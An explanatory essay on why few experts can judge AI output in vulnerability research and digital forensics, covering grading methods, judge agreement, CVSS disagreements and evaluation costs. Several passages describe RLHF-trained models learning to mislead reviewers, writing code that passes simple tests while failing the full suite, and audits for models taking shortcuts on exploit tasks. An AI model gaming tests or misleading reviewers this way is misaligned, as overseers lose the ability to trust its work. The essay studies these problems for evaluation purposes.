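# The shortage of experts who can judge AI work in security and digital forensics

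## What does it take to judge a security or forensic answer?

Computer security work includes finding weaknesses in software and, after a break-in, working out what the intruder did. AI models now attempt both, and somebody has to decide whether their answers are right. For much of this work, that person is an expert judge, meaning an experienced practitioner who can tell correct security or forensic work from work that merely reads well.

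A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that lets someone do something the owner meant to prevent, such as reading other people's records or running their own program on the machine. A proof of concept is an input or program that demonstrates the flaw. It can be as simple as a malformed image file that crashes the viewer. An exploit uses the flaw to get something an attacker wants, which is much harder than demonstrating it. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes ExploitGym, a set of 898 test tasks built on real vulnerabilities. Each task gives the model a proof of concept that triggers the flaw, and the model has to turn it into an exploit that takes control of the target. The most successful of the seven models, Claude Mythos, completed 157 tasks with two hours for each.

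A new vulnerability reported by a model is a candidate finding until someone checks it. The people who maintain the software have to triage it, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and what to do with it. Most of them rate seriousness with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 managed by the non-profit FIRST. Under the current versions of CVSS, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores as low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base score measures severity, not risk, and should not be used alone. Judging risk also takes facts about the company that uses the software, because a critical flaw in a program on one disconnected laptop may matter less to it than a medium one in the login page that all its customers use.

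Digital forensics and incident response means using logs, disks and memory to reconstruct what happened on a computer system, then acting on it. NIST, the US standards institute, divides the forensic part into four phases in its 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*. Analysts collect the data without altering it, examine it to extract what is relevant, analyse what they have extracted, and report. Finding the relevant data can be laborious. In NIST's example, one day's firewall log holds millions of records, of which perhaps five concern the event. *SoK*, a review of timeline methods by Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025), describes event reconstruction as a technique for attempting to infer past activities from digital traces. "Attempting to infer" is suitably cautious, because a forensic analyst cannot repeat the original events to check a conclusion,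 as a vulnerability researcher can by running a program again and watching it crash.

### Three ways to mark the work

The easiest way to mark an answer is to compare it with a known correct answer, called the ground truth. This suits short answers with one correct form, such as the name of a compromised account, the address of the attacker's server, or the file that contains the bug. In capture-the-flag security competitions, the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in deliberately vulnerable software, and competitors show that they broke in by submitting it. This method works only when somebody already knows the answer, so it cannot mark new discoveries. In forensics, it usually requires a staged case, whose makers know what happened.

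When an answer is a program or an input, the marker can run it. CyberGym, another test set that Yan describes, has models write proofs of concept and accepts one only if it crashes the old version of the software but not the repaired one, so no human has to read it. Running the answer suits proofs of concept, exploits and, with more care, repairs to code. It works only when the answer has an effect that a program can detect, and a later section discusses this limit.

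Everything else goes to an expert judge. That includes explanations of why a piece of code is unsafe, severity ratings for a particular company, accounts of what a piece of malware is for, incident reconstructions, and advice on whether to shut a server down immediately. Most real reports need both kinds of checking. In a vulnerability report, a machine can run the proof of concept and compare the list of affected versions with the code history, but a person still has to judge the severity and the proposed remedy. A machine can check much less of an incident report from a real break-in, because there is nothing to run and no answer sheet.

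### A worked example

In an invented case, a company discovers that a stranger has been inside its network and gives a model the logs and a copy of the file server's disk. The model's answer is "the attacker copied the customer file at 02:14 using the backup account". What would an expert judge have to check before accepting this answer?

**Time zones and clock changes.** The file server may keep its log in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and the firewall in local time, and a model that merges the two without converting them will put events in the wrong order. Even within one time zone, a local time can be ambiguous. In central Europe, 02:14 occurs twice on the autumn night when the clocks go back, and it doesn't occur on the spring night when they go forward. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, a 2024 guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners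 in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, recommends using UTC throughout because it has neither time zones nor daylight saving.

The clock may also be wrong. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how intrusion detectors reason about time, cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% kept time to within 10 seconds of a reference clock. They also give a rule for ordering events. If all we know is how far off each clock may be, two timestamps prove an order only when they differ by more than the sum of the two possible errors. Suppose the login server records the backup account logging on at 02:13:50, the file server records the copy at 02:14:05, and each clock may be off by up to 10 seconds. The timestamps are 15 seconds apart but the combined error could be 20 seconds, so they do not prove that the login came before the copy. To show that one led to the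 other, an analyst would need a further link, such as a session number that appears in both logs.

A reviewer also has to work out what the time 02:14 refers to. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish event time, when the recording machine registered the action, from observation time, when the record reached the system that analyses it. If the model read the observation time, the copying took place before 02:14, perhaps hours before if the connection was down. File times follow different rules. NIST explains that when somebody copies a file to a new system, its creation time becomes the time of the copying and its modification time stays the same. A copied customer file on an unfamiliar machine could therefore show that it was created at 02:14 today and last modified in March, which a reader who does not know the rule would take to mean that somebody edited the file before it existed.

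The judge needs to know **where the log came from and who could have changed it**. Some intruders alter or delete the logs on the machine they have entered, so ASD's ACSC advises organisations to forward logs to a separate, protected store. The judge will therefore want to know which copy the model read. For the disk, the standard check is a hash, a short value computed from the data that changes completely if a single bit changes. If the copy and the original have the same hash, the copy is faithful. This check can detect changes made after the evidence was collected, but not changes the intruder made before then.

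Consistent times don't make a log trustworthy, because a forged sequence can be perfectly consistent, as Heinzl and Nissl point out. They also audited 38 papers on detectors that link recorded actions into a graph of cause and effect. In 28 of them, the designers trusted the evidence or put tampering with it out of scope. None of the 38 stated which conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged. Someone judging an answer therefore often can't assume that the software has already dealt with forgery.

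Backup accounts normally copy files at night, so before accepting that an attacker was responsible, the judge has to ask whether this account copies this file every night, whether 02:14 is its usual hour and whether the copy went to its usual place. ASD's ACSC lists logins at odd hours and large exports of data among the signs of an intrusion, but adds that each could be legitimate. Malicious activity can also look innocent, because many intruders now use the administrative tools already on the machine so that they look like staff. Where two explanations are plausible, NIST wants the analyst to try to prove or disprove each and give each due weight in the report. The judge should therefore expect to find the backup schedule among the model's evidence, since a model that never opened it was guessing when it reported an attacker.

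**Missing records.** Many systems overwrite their oldest logs when storage fills up, and an organisation can take as long as 18 months to discover an intrusion, so the relevant logs may be gone by then. Even a logging system that nobody has tampered with drops entries when it is overloaded. If a reliable record shows that the attacker copied a file, a gap elsewhere usually doesn't undermine that finding. But the claim that the attacker copied only the customer file requires evidence that no other file was copied, and one missing hour of log is enough to undermine it.

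**An expert judge has to check whether the conclusion goes beyond the evidence.** The log may show only that a session under the backup account read the customer file at 02:14 UTC, by the file server's clock. That doesn't establish that the file was taken, or who was using the account. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the link between an account and its user as something for investigators to establish separately from the order of events. The session could belong to the intruder, to an employee who knew the password, or to a badly written script. In NIST's account of the method, "no conclusion can yet be drawn" is a proper result of an analysis. The judge has to be ready to pass a model that gives that answer, and to fail one that names a culprit on the same evidence.

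None of these checks is especially deep, but each depends on knowing how a particular system behaves. A person without that knowledge tends not to notice that there is anything to check.

### Four questions behind one mark

After doing all this, the judge must mark the answer pass or fail. That mark depends on at least four questions, which often have different answers: whether the claim is true, whether it is important, whether it is complete, and whether the method was sound.

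Vulnerability findings are often true but unimportant. For example, a model may show, with a proof of concept that works every time, that a certain input crashes a small test tool that customers never receive. Such a finding has almost no value, and a maintainer who has to read fifty like it loses a week.

Checking whether a report is complete takes more work than checking whether its claims are true. Suppose the backup account did copy the customer file at 02:14, but the model failed to mention that the intruder created a new administrator account at 02:31. Every sentence in the report is true, yet the company changes the backup password and closes the case while the intruder still has access. A judge can start checking a stated claim from the records the model cites, but can catch the omission only by examining evidence the model did not cite, which is close to redoing the investigation.

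The method behind an answer matters because grades are used to predict how a model will do on later cases. If the model took "02:14" from a help-desk note in the case folder and never opened the server log, it was right this time but will be wrong when the note is wrong. Most security tests grade only the outcome, as Yan observes, because there are many ways to break into a system. ExploitGym therefore added an audit of transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, to confirm that the model had attacked the intended vulnerability and had not found a shortcut. Forensic analysts have long been expected to do something similar by logging every step of the collection so that a colleague can repeat it. A sound method can still give a false answer, for instance when the intruder forged the log skillfully. That matters to a responder deciding what to do tonight, but somebody who wants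 to know how the model will do on the next case should perhaps care more about the method.

Outcome-based scores also hide differences between failed attempts. Yan notes that a model that finds and reproduces a vulnerability but fails to exploit it can receive the same zero as one that found nothing.

### How often do two judges agree?

Two competent judges may accept every fact in a report and still mark it differently, because one fails it for leaving something out and the other passes it because what it says is true. Evaluators therefore have two people mark some of the same work and measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often both give the same mark, though the raw percentage can make the judges look much more consistent than they are.

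Say that two judges each mark the same 100 reports. Each passes 90, and they agree on 90:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Ninety per cent sounds excellent. But two people who passed 90 reports each at random, without reading a word, would also agree most of the time. Both would pass a given report with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that there could have been:

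kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, at least one judge failed 15 of the reports, but both failed only 5 of those. If the evaluator needs to catch bad reports, these two judges are much less interchangeable than you would expect from their 90% agreement.

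If each judge had passed 50 reports, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rates. When failures are rare, kappa depends on a handful of cases and can change a good deal if one or two of them change. Kappa also measures only agreement, so two judges who both forget to ask about the time zone will agree about 02:14 even if that time is wrong.

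The same distinction applies when the judges are models. ExploitGym used two language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, to audit transcripts, and Yan reports that they agreed on 94% of 313 tasks. If each model had approved half of the runs, kappa would be 0.88. If each had approved 95% of them, they would have agreed about 90.5% of the time by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.37.

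## Why must a specialist judge this work, and how reliable are specialists?

A reader with no security training can often follow an incident report from start to finish without being able to tell whether it is correct. Junior analysts have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### How a wrong report gets past its reader

Readers tend to take good writing as a sign of knowledge. This was reasonable when people wrote all the reports, because someone who could describe a memory error in the right vocabulary had usually studied one. But a language model can produce that vocabulary without examining the evidence.

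*Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) tested how well specialists can tell genuine threat intelligence from fake by reading alone. Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that defenders share with one another. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports about hacking groups, then gave it the first sentence of a genuine text and had it make up the rest. One invented text placed APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, in Moscow. Ten professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each labelled 28 genuine and 28 invented texts as true or fake.

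The ten professionals called an invented text true 220 times out of 280 (79%), and a genuine one 206 times out of 280 (74%). That makes 266 correct labels out of 560, or 47.5%, slightly worse than chance. (The researchers also give an accuracy of 36.8%, which does not match their table.) The fakes that the professionals caught tended to contain more language errors, which current models rarely make. The group was small, and the test was made harder because the researchers did not let participants look anything up. A quick search would have corrected the claim about APT41. Still, the result suggests that specialists can tell almost nothing from the text alone.

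Whether a finding matters often depends on facts that are not in the report. Suppose a model reads a company's source code and reports that a page for administrators passes whatever the user types straight to the customer database. The report may be right about the code, but the company may have put the page behind a gateway that only two engineers can reach, or connected it to a database that holds only test records. The model had only the code, so neither fact would be in its report, but a specialist knows to ask about them.

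Practitioners notice the same gap in ordinary work. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users rate written descriptions of vulnerabilities. Participants commented 67 times that they lacked the context to judge a flaw's impact on the data or the service. They said this only three times about whether the attack needed a user's help, which depends much less on how the software is installed.

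A model can leave out far more than the one administrator account missing from the earlier example. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a review of AI for threat intelligence, includes a test of three models on extracting indicators, which are the network addresses, file hashes and similar details that defenders use to recognise an attack. The models produced far fewer false indicators than rule-based tools, but they recovered only a quarter to a third of the indicators in the answer key. Someone who checked every item on such a list could be impressed by it even though most of the attacker's addresses remained unblocked.

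Automatically comparing the report's wording with that of a reference report doesn't solve this. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), another review, describes CyberThreat-Eval, a test drawn from Microsoft's own security operations. Models have to sort 488 articles, search in depth across 55 web addresses and draft full reports. The test's designers criticise the usual text-similarity scores for measuring surface resemblance and missing factual accuracy and completeness. None of the models told complex threat actors apart well enough to satisfy an analyst.

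Refuting a false claim can also take far longer than making it. Suppose a model reports that a program copies data from an image file without checking that the data fits. A reviewer can confirm this with one image that crashes the program, but refuting it means showing that no such image exists. The reviewer has to find every place from which the program reaches the copying code and check whether an earlier step has already rejected oversized images. Failing to crash the program doesn't refute the report, because a different image might succeed. If a model writes one false report every two minutes and a specialist needs two hours to refute each one, the model writes 240 reports in eight hours, and the specialist needs 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, to refute them.

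### Developers and students as reviewers

The shortage would be less severe if ordinary software developers could do some of this checking. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds. None found all seven. Developers who reported more of the real flaws also tended to report more flaws that did not exist, so the apparent differences in skill probably came partly from how readily they reported flaws. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

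Developers may not be thinking about security when they review code. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code. In a related experiment with 146 participants, most of them software developers, a prompt also helped, but many still could not detect missing input checks when the code did not suggest a familiar attack. The checklist result does not rule out using checklists to mark finished reports, which is a different task from finding flaws in code.

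In both experiments, people were reading ordinary code. Judging work may be harder when a model trained to win people's approval wrote it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model until the second predicts high ratings for its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch.

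The study used two models of about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote short programs. For each task, people judged the answers a model gave to 250 questions before and after the training. The 35 reviewers of the reading answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The 10 reviewers of the programs were computing and electronics students with experience in Python. They had ten minutes to judge a program, and could write tests and run it.

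| Task | What the training rewarded | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

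The models barely improved at either task. The reviewers were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so reviewers relied on simple tests, which the training had taught the model to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program had passed 58.3% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

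The percentages are out of date because current models are much stronger than these two. The reviewers also weren't security specialists and had limited time. The mechanism is harder to dismiss, because if the people who rate answers overlook a certain kind of error, training a model on their ratings does not penalize that error.

### Specialists rating severity

Specialists have a smaller advantage over novices than one might expect. Allodi and colleagues had three groups rate vulnerabilities with CVSS, in an experiment summarised by Wunder and colleagues. Computer science students were less accurate than security experts and information security students, but those two groups' scores also varied widely.

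Wunder and colleagues studied version 3.1 of CVSS, in which a rater answers eight questions about a vulnerability and a formula turns the answers into a score. They focused on three questions that experienced raters had told them caused arguments: whether the attack comes over a network or needs local access, whether it depends on a user's action, and whether it affects anything beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls scope. Their 196 participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average.

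About 70% of the raters said that the attack on a flaw in Google Chrome came over the network, and 30% said that it was local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% said local and 40% said network. One participant wrote of scope, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," and the raters split roughly 60 to 40 on it for every vulnerability that the researchers tested.

The answer to a single question can change a flaw's severity rating. For example, an attacker might easily exploit a flaw over the network, without an account, once a user opens something, and gain full control of the data and the service. The CVSS version 3.1 formula gives that flaw a score of 8.8 (high) if the effects stay within the vulnerable component and 9.6 (critical) if they do not.

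Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, mixed with two new ones. This time, 68% of them gave at least one repeated vulnerability a different severity, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings fell into a different severity band. Half of the repeated ratings were for weaknesses that some participants did not consider vulnerabilities, such as a server that reveals its version number. Excluding these makes little difference, because 25 of the other 59 ratings also changed.

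The researchers chose questions that people argue about, so these figures probably overstate the disagreement on an average vulnerability. Some of the disagreement also came from ignorance of the rules. In a stored cross-site scripting attack, malicious code sits in a web page and runs in the browser of anyone who visits. The official examples from FIRST count the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of raters did. About 30% of the participants had never read the documentation. Years of CVSS experience made no measurable difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the documentation while rating did better. CVSS version 4.0 has since dropped the scope question and split user interaction into active and passive kinds, which may have removed some of these disputes.

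Companies seem to know that one person's rating is unreliable. Participants reported that an average of ten people took part in a CVSS assessment, and only 6% said colleagues never reviewed their scores.

### Forensic examiners with the same evidence

Digital forensics has less research of this kind. *Constructing digital evidence*, a thesis by Nina Sunde, notes that relatively few empirical studies examine how police experts in digital evidence work. In 2021 Sunde and Itiel Dror, a researcher on cognitive bias, published one such study. It measured reliability, meaning whether examiners with the same evidence and background information get the same results, and how far irrelevant background information changes what examiners find.

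A study of digital forensic examiners had 53 participants from eight countries, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. All of them examined the same evidence, but the researchers divided them into four groups and varied what they told each group about the case. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law and justice, reports that some groups recorded more traces than others.

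Examiners' inconsistency matters at least as much as their bias when they are used as judges. Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* describes low consistency in what examiners observed, how they interpreted it and what they concluded. Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias* puts the reliability below 0.667, which researchers often treat as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Disagreement about observations is a particular problem because examiners cannot interpret a trace they have not noticed.

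An expert judging AI work also has background information, and may know which company made the model or that a respected colleague has already approved the report. Wen and colleagues dealt with the first by not telling reviewers which version of the model had written an answer. Simply Forensic's summary recommends giving examiners only the context relevant to their task, but somebody has to decide what is relevant. In the earlier example of the copied customer file, the judge needs the backup schedule but is better off not knowing the manager's suspicions about a particular employee.

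A second examiner can catch some errors, provided they look at the evidence. Researchers found that review at the reporting stage was sporadic among Norwegian digital forensic practitioners and dealt mainly with language, grammar and spelling. The most thorough review is a complete second analysis by someone not involved in the case, which roughly doubles the work.

### What proficiency tests can measure

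The older forensic sciences, such as fingerprint comparison, have long had ways of testing examiners. In a proficiency test, a provider sends examiners samples whose origin it knows and marks their answers. The results show a laboratory whether an examiner can meet an acceptable standard on that kind of material. In an error-rate study, often called a black-box study, researchers give many such samples to many examiners and count the wrong answers without examining how they were reached. For fingerprints, the two main errors are declaring a match between prints from different people and missing a match between prints from the same person.

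Even a simple error rate depends on how researchers count inconclusive answers. Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of prints, and the two prints in each pair come from different people. The examiners wrongly declare a match for 2 pairs, correctly exclude 48, and call the other 50 inconclusive. The false-match rate is 2% if the researchers divide by all 100 pairs, and 4% if they divide by the 50 definite answers. If they count every inconclusive answer as a failure, the examiners failed on 52%. None of these calculations is always right. An inconclusive answer may be the only honest one for a smudged print, but an examiner can also use it to avoid difficult comparisons, so it is better to record these answers separately.

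If 95 of the 100 pairs in a test match, someone who declares a match every time will score 95%. Researchers who study fingerprint testing therefore recommend using equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, and including a control group of untrained people to measure what expertise adds.

Examiners who know that they are being tested may take more time than they would in routine casework. They also know that someone they don't know will mark their answers, and usually no detective has told them that the suspect confessed. An open test therefore measures how well examiners work under good conditions, which may be much better than how they normally work. Blind tests avoid this by putting invented cases into the normal workload, and Simply Forensic's summary of Sunde and Dror recommends them for digital forensics. Preparing them in that field takes a lot of work, because each invented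 case needs a whole disk that looks as if somebody has been using it for months.

Forensic Resources' *Results from a black box study for digital forensic examiners*, written for defence lawyers, reports that examiners' accuracy varied widely. The researchers compared scores with the size and accreditation of each examiner's laboratory, the examiner's education and training, and whether the examiner worked full time, had testified in court or had taken proficiency tests. They also looked at certification, and only completing a certification programme was associated with better scores. This does not prove that certification improves examiners, since better examiners may be more likely to seek it.

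Together with the CVSS results and the 2013 code reviews, this makes years of service a poor way to choose expert judges. But nearly everyone in these studies already worked in the field, so the results provide little evidence of how a complete outsider would have done. Knowledge of the particular system and its rules seems to be a better criterion, and an evaluator can test for it. Knowledge of language models may need separate testing. The 2026 review of open-source intelligence cites a survey in which experienced threat-intelligence professionals had a median familiarity with such models of only 2 out of 5.

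### Do specialists disagree about whether a flaw exists?

One could still argue that specialists disagree mainly about severity and interpretation, and much less about whether a flaw exists. If so, an evaluator could trust one specialist to determine whether a flaw exists and reserve panels for judging its severity.

The studies give this argument only partial support. The developers in the 2013 experiment had to say which flaws existed, and they missed real ones and reported false ones. Sunde and Dror's examiners were already inconsistent in what they observed, before interpreting it. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment were either correct or not, and reviewers misjudged 31.3% of them even before RLHF.

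However, the developers and the forensic examiners had to search for what they reported. When two people search the same material, many of their differences arise because one noticed something the other missed. If the first points to the line of code or the log entry, the second will often agree. Disputes about severity are harder to resolve because both raters may already have all the facts.

An expert judge who receives a candidate finding with a file name, a line number and a working proof of concept has much less searching to do, so judges should agree more often. Without a proof of concept, the judge still has to search for an earlier check that would make the claim false, and can miss it. The argument is therefore plausible for well-documented findings, but none of these experiments tested it directly by giving specialists individual candidate findings, letting them investigate properly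 and measuring how often they agreed. The argument is weaker for incident reports, because deciding whether the account is complete always requires a search.

### What one expert's mark is worth

Where experts disagree, one expert's grade is evidence about the right answer but cannot serve as ground truth. An evaluator who treats it as ground truth will mark the model down whenever the expert is wrong and the model is right.

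When automatic judges are scored by how often they agree with an expert, one that repeats the expert's mistakes can score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose an expert marks 100 reports and gets 15 wrong. A perfect automatic judge would agree with the expert on 85. A judge that makes the same 15 mistakes and 10 more of its own would be right on only 75 reports but agree with the expert on 90.

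Something close to this happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. Human reviewers' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with one another. A crude automatic check, which ran only the two simplest tests, matched the reviewers' judgements almost as well, with a correlation of 0.59. The full set of tests, which defined whether a program was correct, had a correlation of only 0.49 with those judgements. The crude check was also the training signal that led the model to write the misleading programs. The reviewers were students, and specialists might have judged the programs more accurately, but an evaluator can't find that out by measuring agreement alone.

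A better reference answer usually takes several people working independently and with enough time. The correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions, for example, came from three to five people working without a time limit. If the dispute is about a rule, as with user interaction in CVSS, the panel should look up the rule before voting. If two specialists have seen the same evidence and still disagree on whether a flaw's severity is medium or high, the marking scheme can accept either answer. Evaluators should also test an automatic judge on some cases whose answers don't depend on an expert's word, such as flaws they planted themselves.

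## How few such judges are there, and what does the shortage stop evaluators from measuring?

Nobody knows how many people can judge expert-level security work. Professional bodies and recruiters count the security workforce, but most of the jobs in their figures have little to do with judging an exploit or an incident reconstruction.

### What the workforce figures count

The best-known figure is a global shortage of 4.7 million security professionals, which NIST's *Cybersecurity Workforce Demand* (2025) takes from a 2024 study by ISC2, a professional body that certifies security staff. ISC2 used to calculate the shortage by asking people how many security staff their organisations needed, then subtracting the number already working. That number was 5.5 million in 2024, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024).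 The 4.7 million is therefore an estimate of how many more staff respondents thought they needed, not a count of advertised or funded jobs.

ISC2 has since stopped publishing the estimate. It explains in *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), based on a survey of 16,029 people, that respondents now rank a shortage of skills above a shortage of people. About 22% said their teams needed skills in digital forensics and incident response, down three percentage points from the year before.

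Advertised jobs are easier to count. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) found 235,786 US postings in the first nine months of the year, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Of these, 4.6% were for offence (attacking systems to find their weaknesses), 3.6% for incident response and 2.3% for research. Together these categories had just under 25,000 postings, some of them for beginners.

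Forensic jobs are a similarly small part of the market. NICE (2025), a US government programme for security education, reported 514,359 job listings over twelve months. CyberSeek (2025) classed 19,525 of these as investigation, the category closest to digital forensics, and 355,590 as oversight and governance. A listing can fall into several categories, but fewer than 4% of listings include investigation.

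None of these figures is a count of expert judges, and there seems to be no published estimate of their number. An estimate would be difficult to produce because years of experience do not show whose judgements are accurate. The number also depends on the task. Someone who can quickly tell whether a flaw in a web browser is real may be unable to judge flaws in car software, so any one study can draw on only some of the experts.

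The forensic pool is probably smaller than the one for vulnerability research. In *DFPulse*, Hargreaves, Breitinger and colleagues (2024) report what they describe as the largest survey of digital forensic practitioners so far. They advertised it on professional mailing lists, on social media and at a conference, and 122 people completed it. Only seven had incident response in industry as their main job, while 75 worked mainly for the police or another government agency. Among respondents, 59% almost always write reports as part of an investigation, but only 19.7% almost always give expert testimony. This suggests that defending a conclusion against a hostile expert is a much less common experience than writing one down, though it doesn't show that the rest would testify badly, since many cases never reach court.

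Police in England and Wales cannot fill their existing forensic posts. Forensic Capability Network's *National Forensic Strategic Threat & Risk Assessment (ForSTRA) 2026* (2026) reports a vacancy rate of about 40% in police digital forensics, against an industry benchmark of around 1.9%. About 26,000 devices are waiting for analysis, and waiting times have risen by 32%. The units also spend roughly 4,500 days a year on validation, or testing that their tools and methods work. At 220 working days a year, that is full-time work for about 20 people, and it is similar to the work an evaluator would want from them.

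### Why most specialists are not available

Much of the work is confidential, so evaluators can't post a question on a public forum and wait for the one person who knows the system. They keep their best tasks private, partly because a model trained on the answers would get an inflated score. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, describes its test suite as proprietary in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Real material is even harder to share, because attackers could use an unfixed vulnerability and the disk from a real break-in is full of other people's data. Government material may also require a security clearance, and nobody seems to have published how many suitable judges that rules out.

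Conflicts of interest rule out other experts. The specialists who best understand what current models can do in security often work for the companies that make them, as employees or contractors. Irregular, for example, calls OpenAI and Anthropic its partners. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recounts what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator could exclude everyone with such ties, but would lose some of the most knowledgeable people. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter with a milder request, that evaluators disclose their conflicts and take steps to limit them.

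The specialists who remain have other work. Evaluators need them to write test tasks, AI companies need them for red-teaming (attacking a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses), and their own employers need them most of all. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* summarises a survey of security teams by ProjectDiscovery, a company that sells vulnerability-scanning tools. At organisations with 5,000 or more employees, nearly half of the teams close or postpone findings without fully verifying them because they lack the time. Most large companies have more than a thousand untriaged findings, and about a quarter have more than ten thousand.

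ProjectDiscovery has a commercial interest in this problem, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. It is still hard to dismiss the result that, among teams that skip full verification, 57% say at least three in four of the findings they do check are real. These teams are leaving probable flaws in their own systems unexamined, so they are unlikely to lend anyone to a research study. AI testing tools now produce a large share of the new findings, and even Anthropic has a backlog of findings from its own model, which the next section describes.

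### The hours in one study

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare three models on 100 tasks that no program can mark. Each model attempts each task five times, because its answers vary between attempts. Two judges mark every output so that the evaluator can measure their agreement, and each judgement takes 45 minutes.

100 tasks × 3 models × 5 runs = 1,500 outputs

1,500 outputs × 2 judges × 0.75 hours = 2,250 hours

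That is about 56 forty-hour weeks, or more than a year of full-time work for one specialist. If the evaluator finds ten specialists who can each spare one day a week, the marking takes 28 weeks. By then, the companies may well have replaced all three models.

The total leaves out writing the tasks, training the judges and settling their disagreements. If the two judges disagree on a fifth of the outputs and a third judge marks those, that adds 225 hours. Forty-five minutes per output is also a modest estimate, since refuting one false claim about a memory error can take hours.

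Running the models costs much less than having specialists mark the results. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked with Irregular on tests that gave models unusually large budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run and a maximum below $60. At $10 each, the 1,500 runs in the example cost $15,000. Marking them costs $337,500 if we assume specialists charge $150 an hour.

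An evaluator who can't afford this has to cut something, and each cut removes a particular piece of knowledge:

| Change to the study | Expert hours | What the evaluator no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,250 | |
| One judge per output | 1,125 | How often judges would have disagreed |
| One run per task | 450 | Whether a model succeeds reliably or was lucky |
| 20 tasks in place of 100 | 450 | Whether a moderate difference between models is real |
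| 10 minutes per judgement | 500 | What the answers left out |

Using fewer tasks makes scores much less precise. A score of 50% on 100 tasks, with one run each, has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. On 20 tasks the margin is about 22 points, so a model that scores 60% and one that scores 40% could easily be equally good.

AISI's work also shows why evaluators will want more and longer runs. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Short runs will therefore miss some of what a model can do. Evaluators can fix this by spending more on computing if marking is automatic, but if a person has to mark the results, longer runs also tend to give that person more to read.

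### Tasks that no person has timed

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is a measurement of how people perform on the same tasks. METR, a US nonprofit that tests frontier models, relies heavily on baselines because it expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. A model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take skilled people four hours has a time horizon of about four hours.

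The method needs human completion times for long tasks, but few have been measured. When METR published *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had measured human times, and METR had to estimate the rest. If METR estimates that a group of tasks takes 16 hours but skilled people need only eight, a model that solves half of them will appear to have a 16-hour horizon when the correct figure is eight. Such errors can affect the models whose horizons matter most, because those models can do long tasks, for which most of the times are estimates.

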